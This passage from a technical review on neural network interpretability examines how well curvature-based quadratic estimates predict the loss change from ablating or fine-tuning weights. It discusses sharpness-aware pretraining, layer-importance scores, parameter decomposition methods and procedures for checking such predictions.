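Subquadratic growth also explains why training with a large learning rate doesn't diverge. On an exact quadratic with curvature 1, a learning rate of 3 doubles the distance from the minimum at every step. The loss log cosh x has the same curvature at its minimum but grows more slowly away from it, and gradient descent with the same learning rate ends up alternating between about 1.29 and −1.29. Training oscillates similarly in real networks, which is indirect evidence that their losses also grow subquadratically. However, Ma and colleagues examined the loss mainly along gradients, and it may have a different shape along an ablation path.

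The best test on language models uses fine-tuning instead of ablation. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 60 million weights on web text and fine-tuned them on code. For each run, they computed ½ΔᵀHΔ, where Δ is the weight change from fine-tuning and H is the Hessian of the pretraining loss, and compared it with the measured rise in that loss. The quadratic estimate was usually too high, and its accuracy depended on how they had trained the model.

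| Setting | Quadratic closer to the measured loss | Quadratic further above it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Less (12 billion tokens at the low end) | More (192 billion at the high end) |
| Pretraining optimizer | SAM | AdamW |
| Highest learning rate in pretraining | Larger | Smaller |
| Learning rate in fine-tuning | Smaller | Larger |

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) moves the weights a short way uphill at each step, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This favours flat minima. A larger learning rate in fine-tuning probably makes the quadratic less accurate because it moves the weights further. In the other three rows, the quadratic was less accurate where the curvature along Δ was higher, as one would expect if sharp directions flatten out soonest.

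Watts and colleagues leave out the slope term gᵀΔ because long pretraining makes the gradient small. If learning code also slightly improves a model's predictions on web text, leaving the term out would explain part of the overestimate.

Curvature was still useful for reducing the damage. At equal performance on code, the pretraining loss rose by 0.1 for the model pretrained with SAM and by 0.5 for the AdamW model. In a model with a billion weights, using SAM for only the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics, though it did not help after fine-tuning on music. Overestimating the damage is fairly safe when the goal is to prevent it, since the real loss is no worse than predicted, but it produces false positives when the goal is to find out what a network uses.

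By contrast, the K-FAC estimates for CurvDelta were far too low. Gradient scaling may explain part of that, but underestimates are also more likely with this method because it selects directions for their low curvature. If the curvature along a direction starts near zero and cannot be negative, it can rise much more than it can fall. The same applies to any method that deletes the lowest-ranked directions.

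### Slopes, updates and removals

Layer-importance scores based on gradients, fine-tuning and ablation can differ greatly. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) gave each layer of a model three scores: the size of its gradient, how much fine-tuning changed its weights, and how much the loss rose when they bypassed it. They call these a tangent, a chord and a jump, because the gradient is measured at one point, fine-tuning connects two points, and bypassing a layer is a single large change.

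In transformers, the size of a layer's gradient had an average rank correlation of +0.47 with the damage from bypassing that layer and −0.66 with how much fine-tuning changed it. Bypass damage and fine-tuning change had an average correlation of −0.39 across eight transformers with up to 14 billion weights. Bypassing early layers did the most damage, while fine-tuning mostly changed the late ones. The correlation between bypass damage and fine-tuning change was close to zero in two larger transformers and averaged +0.24 in four Mamba models, which use a running memory instead of attention.

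The fine-tuning used LoRA, but fine-tuning all the weights of 13 models gave correlations of the same sign. In transformers, the first layer accounts for an average of 62% of the total bypass cost, but leaving it out only changed the correlation from −0.39 to −0.35.

The quadratic approximation predicts some of this disagreement. With slope g and curvature H, the step that lowers the loss most is −H⁻¹g, so a layer with high curvature should change less in fine-tuning. Deleting that layer should also raise the loss more. Suppose two layers have slopes of 1, weights of size 2, and curvatures of 10 and 1. Fine-tuning should move them by 0.1 and 1, while the curvature terms add 20 and 2 to the loss when the layers are deleted. The layer that matters more for the model's current behaviour can therefore matter less for learning something new.

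The correlation of +0.47 does not test the quadratic approximation, because it uses only the size of the gradient, while the approximation also uses the weights and the curvature. Abbes and colleagues argue that higher-order terms matter for ablation because the weights being removed are large. This is plausible, but finding out how much those terms matter would require comparing the quadratic prediction, −gᵀθ + ½θᵀHθ, with the measured change in loss when each layer is bypassed.

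Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought*, a paper on shortening language models' written reasoning. They estimated how much each reasoning token contributes to the final answer by multiplying the token's activation at each layer by the gradient of the answer's log-probability. This product is a first-order estimate of the effect of setting that activation to zero. To check it, they scaled one activation at a time down to zero in stages and measured the log-probability at each stage. The median drop stayed within about 10% of the prediction at every stage, including complete removal.

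This is surprisingly good for an estimate that leaves out curvature. However, the test covered only eight solutions to school mathematics problems by one model with 1.5 billion weights, and the quarter of activations whose removal had the largest effects. A median can also hide large errors in individual cases. Zhao and colleagues selected the most important 30% of tokens by the estimate and by real removal. The two selections shared 72% of their tokens, compared with 30% expected by chance.

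The estimate may be this accurate because each removal is small compared with the whole computation. It zeroes one token's activation at one layer and leaves every other token intact. Deleting a weight component changes the computation at every token, so the estimate is less likely to be as accurate for weights.

### From gradients to ablation in parameter decomposition

Researchers who split weights into components have moved away from local estimates. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first of these decomposition methods, *attribution-based parameter decomposition*. It looks for components that add up to the original weights, are individually simple, and are mostly unnecessary on any one input.

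Ideally, one would test which components the network needs for an input by removing them in every possible combination, but 100 components would require about 10³⁰ runs. The method instead scores each component by multiplying it by the gradient of each output with respect to the weights. It then runs the network with only the highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output.

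The method recovered the known mechanisms of three kinds of toy network, but it needed careful tuning. Braun and colleagues suspected that this was partly due to the gradient scores, because first-order estimates become unreliable when part of the network is saturated. In the example with w = 8, the slope gives a predicted drop of 0.0027 in the probability of the right answer when w is removed, but the actual drop is 0.5. Braun and colleagues suggested averaging gradients along a path or learning which components to mask.

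Five months later, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, took the second route. They split each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, and for each piece trained a small network to predict its *causal importance* g on a given input, a number from 0 to 1. During training, they multiply each piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A piece with g = 1 always stays intact, while a piece with g = 0 can shrink by any amount or nearly disappear. The training penalizes changes in the network's output, and also penalizes high values of g. A piece can therefore keep a low importance only if the network works without it.

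Random ablation shows that the saturated weight matters. If w = 8 had an importance of zero, multiplying it by random values would change the model's prediction by an average KL divergence of 0.10, more than nine times what the quadratic approximation predicts for removing w completely. Halving w changes the prediction by only 0.016, so training could give w an importance between 0 and 1.

The new method succeeded on all the earlier toy networks and on two harder ones that the first method struggled with. But it also replaced full-sized components with rank-one pieces and no longer needed the number of active components in advance, so we can't tell from this success how much the gradient scores had contributed to the first method's problems. The rank-one pieces still need to be grouped when a mechanism spans several of them.

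Random ablation can miss rare combinations. Suppose a method gives 100 pieces an importance of zero, and on some input 50 of them each add 1 to an output and the other 50 each subtract 1. Their contributions sum to zero, and applying random multipliers typically changes the sum by about 3 in either direction. Keeping the first 50 and deleting the others changes the output by 50, but random sampling will essentially never produce this combination. *Adversarial ablation* searches for the allowed combination that does the most damage and trains against it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues used it in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to decompose a language model with 67 million parameters.

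These methods give strong reason not to rely on first-order estimates to decide what a network needs on each input. They provide less evidence about curvature, since none of the three compares its importance scores with a second-order prediction. A useful test would be to compute the loss increase that curvature predicts from removing each learned component on individual inputs, then check whether it ranks the components similarly to those scores. Local information may be enough to find useful directions even if it misjudges how much removing them increases the loss. For example, local loss landscape decomposition uses only gradients, and its directions still worked over fairly long distances in toy networks.

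### How to check a prediction

Removing a component gradually can show where a prediction fails. In the procedure below, δ is the change that removes the component completely, so α = 0.5 removes half of it.

```
θ = trained weights
slope = gᵀδ;   curvature = δᵀHδ;   output curvature = δᵀFδ
for α = 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1:
    set the weights to θ + αδ and run the model on fresh examples
    compare the rise in loss with          α × slope + ½α² × curvature
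    compare the KL divergence from the
        original predictions with          ½α² × output curvature
record the smallest α at which prediction and measurement
    differ by more than a chosen amount, such as 20%
repeat for groups of components, and for random steps as long as δ
```

Measuring the KL divergence as well as the loss reveals changes that help some examples and hurt others. Testing one component takes about as much computation as seven or eight gradients on the same examples. That is too much for millions of directions, so one would test a sample from the top, middle and bottom of the ranking.

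For the saturated weight, the results for the loss are:

| Share of w removed | Predicted rise | Measured rise | Measured ÷ predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.00038 | 0.00041 | 1.1 |
| 25% | 0.0013 | 0.0021 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 0.0040 | 0.0178 | 4.4 |
| 75% | 0.0080 | 0.127 | 16 |
| 100% | 0.013 | 0.693 | 52 |

With a tolerance of 20%, the prediction fails at a step size somewhere between 10% and 25%, so someone who tested only smaller steps would conclude that it works. At very small α, rounding errors can be larger than the measured rise, and a direction with zero curvature may show fourth-power growth, so it helps to plot the whole curve instead of relying on one point.

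The prediction should use the full Hessian or Fisher matrix. This requires only the matrix's product with δ. If the scores came from K-FAC, the difference between the K-FAC estimate and the full quadratic estimate is K-FAC's error, and the difference between the full estimate and the measured change in loss comes from higher-order terms. These comparisons would help explain the huge errors in CurvDelta's predictions.

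### Groups and random controls

Groups need separate tests because the changes in loss from single removals do not sum to the change from removing the whole group. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, replaced hidden units in image classifiers with constants and examined how the units' effects on the loss interact. In random blocks of 32 units from one layer, 85% of the Hessian's mass was off the diagonal, and a method that scores units separately ignores that part. The diagonal entries were still larger than average, since they held 15% of the mass but made up only 3% of the entries.

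Recomputing the scores along the way also helps. Asiaee tested the reduced classifiers by copying some activations from one image's run into another's, in both the original and the reduced network, and counting how often the two networks then chose the same class. With half the units replaced, choosing them all at once by a second-order score gave 58.4% agreement, recomputing the scores along the way gave 61.4%, and choosing units at random gave 53.8%.

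Random choices did even better when fewer units were replaced. With a quarter of them replaced, choosing units by the second-order score gave 72.0% agreement and choosing at random gave 72.3%. A simpler score, which multiplies the variance of a unit's activation by the squared size of its outgoing weights, gave 85.8%. Without the random control, 72.0% might have looked like evidence that the second-order score identifies unimportant units.

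For weight directions, the random steps used for comparison should be as long as the ablation. Removing the part of a weight matrix W that lies along a random direction changes W too little for a fair comparison. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, that part is typically about 1/4,096 of the length of W. But a random step of equal length adds noise instead of removing something, so it is also worth deleting random sets of directions from the same basis, with the same total squared length as the ablation.

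All of these measurements should come before retraining. When Asiaee pruned one layer of an image transformer, accuracy ranged from under 3% to over 84% depending on the method. After ten epochs of retraining, every method, including random choice, finished within 0.7 points of the original 84.6%.

Another test is whether a score depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, so it should leave the ranking of units unchanged too. Asiaee rescaled units by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared the units chosen before and after. For a method that keeps the units with the most variable activations, the two sets overlapped by 0.35, close to the roughly 0.33 expected for two random halves. The simpler score from the last test chose exactly the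 same units both times.

### Using more than one point

If a quadratic estimate fails partway along the path, one can stop there, compute the slope and curvature again, and continue. For the saturated weight, dividing the path into equal parts gives:

| Number of parts | Predicted rise in loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.013 |
| 2 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.531 |
| 8 | 0.651 |
| Measured | 0.693 |

Re-estimating the curvature on each of eight parts of the path takes about as much computation as 24 gradients. Measuring the loss with w removed takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer, so re-estimating is a poor way to predict a single ablation. It is more useful for finding where along the path the curvature changes, or for deciding what to remove next once some components are gone.

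*Integrated gradients* uses only gradients. It averages them over several points on the path and multiplies the average by δ. With five evenly spaced points, this gives 0.665 for the saturated weight. For one component, it has the same drawback as re-estimating, but the same five gradients can also divide the total change in loss among any number of components. These shares describe the effect of shrinking all the components together, so they can differ from the effects of ablating each one separately. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, removing both weights raises the loss by 0.5, and integrated gradients assigns 0.25 to each weight, although removing either one alone also raises the loss by 0.5.

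*Finite differences* measure curvature over a chosen distance. The second difference is

[L(θ + tv) − 2L(θ) + L(θ − tv)] / t²

where v is a unit vector. For the saturated weight, a very small t gives the local curvature of 0.000335, while t = 8 gives 0.0108, about 32 times as much. A large difference between the two is a quick warning that the curvature changes along the way. The method also picks up the curvature that automatic differentiation misses in ReLU networks.

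| Method | Computation | What it gives | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ablation | One forward pass per component or group | The exact effect | Too many components and combinations to try them all |
| Finite differences | Two forward passes per direction, plus one at the original weights | Curvature over a chosen distance | Rounding errors when the distance is small |
| Re-estimated quadratic | About three gradients per point | Where the curvature changes | Takes more computation than direct ablation |
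| Integrated gradients | One gradient per point | A share of the total for every component | Shares describe joint removal only |
| Learned importance under random ablation | A full training run | Importance on each input | Can miss rare combinations |
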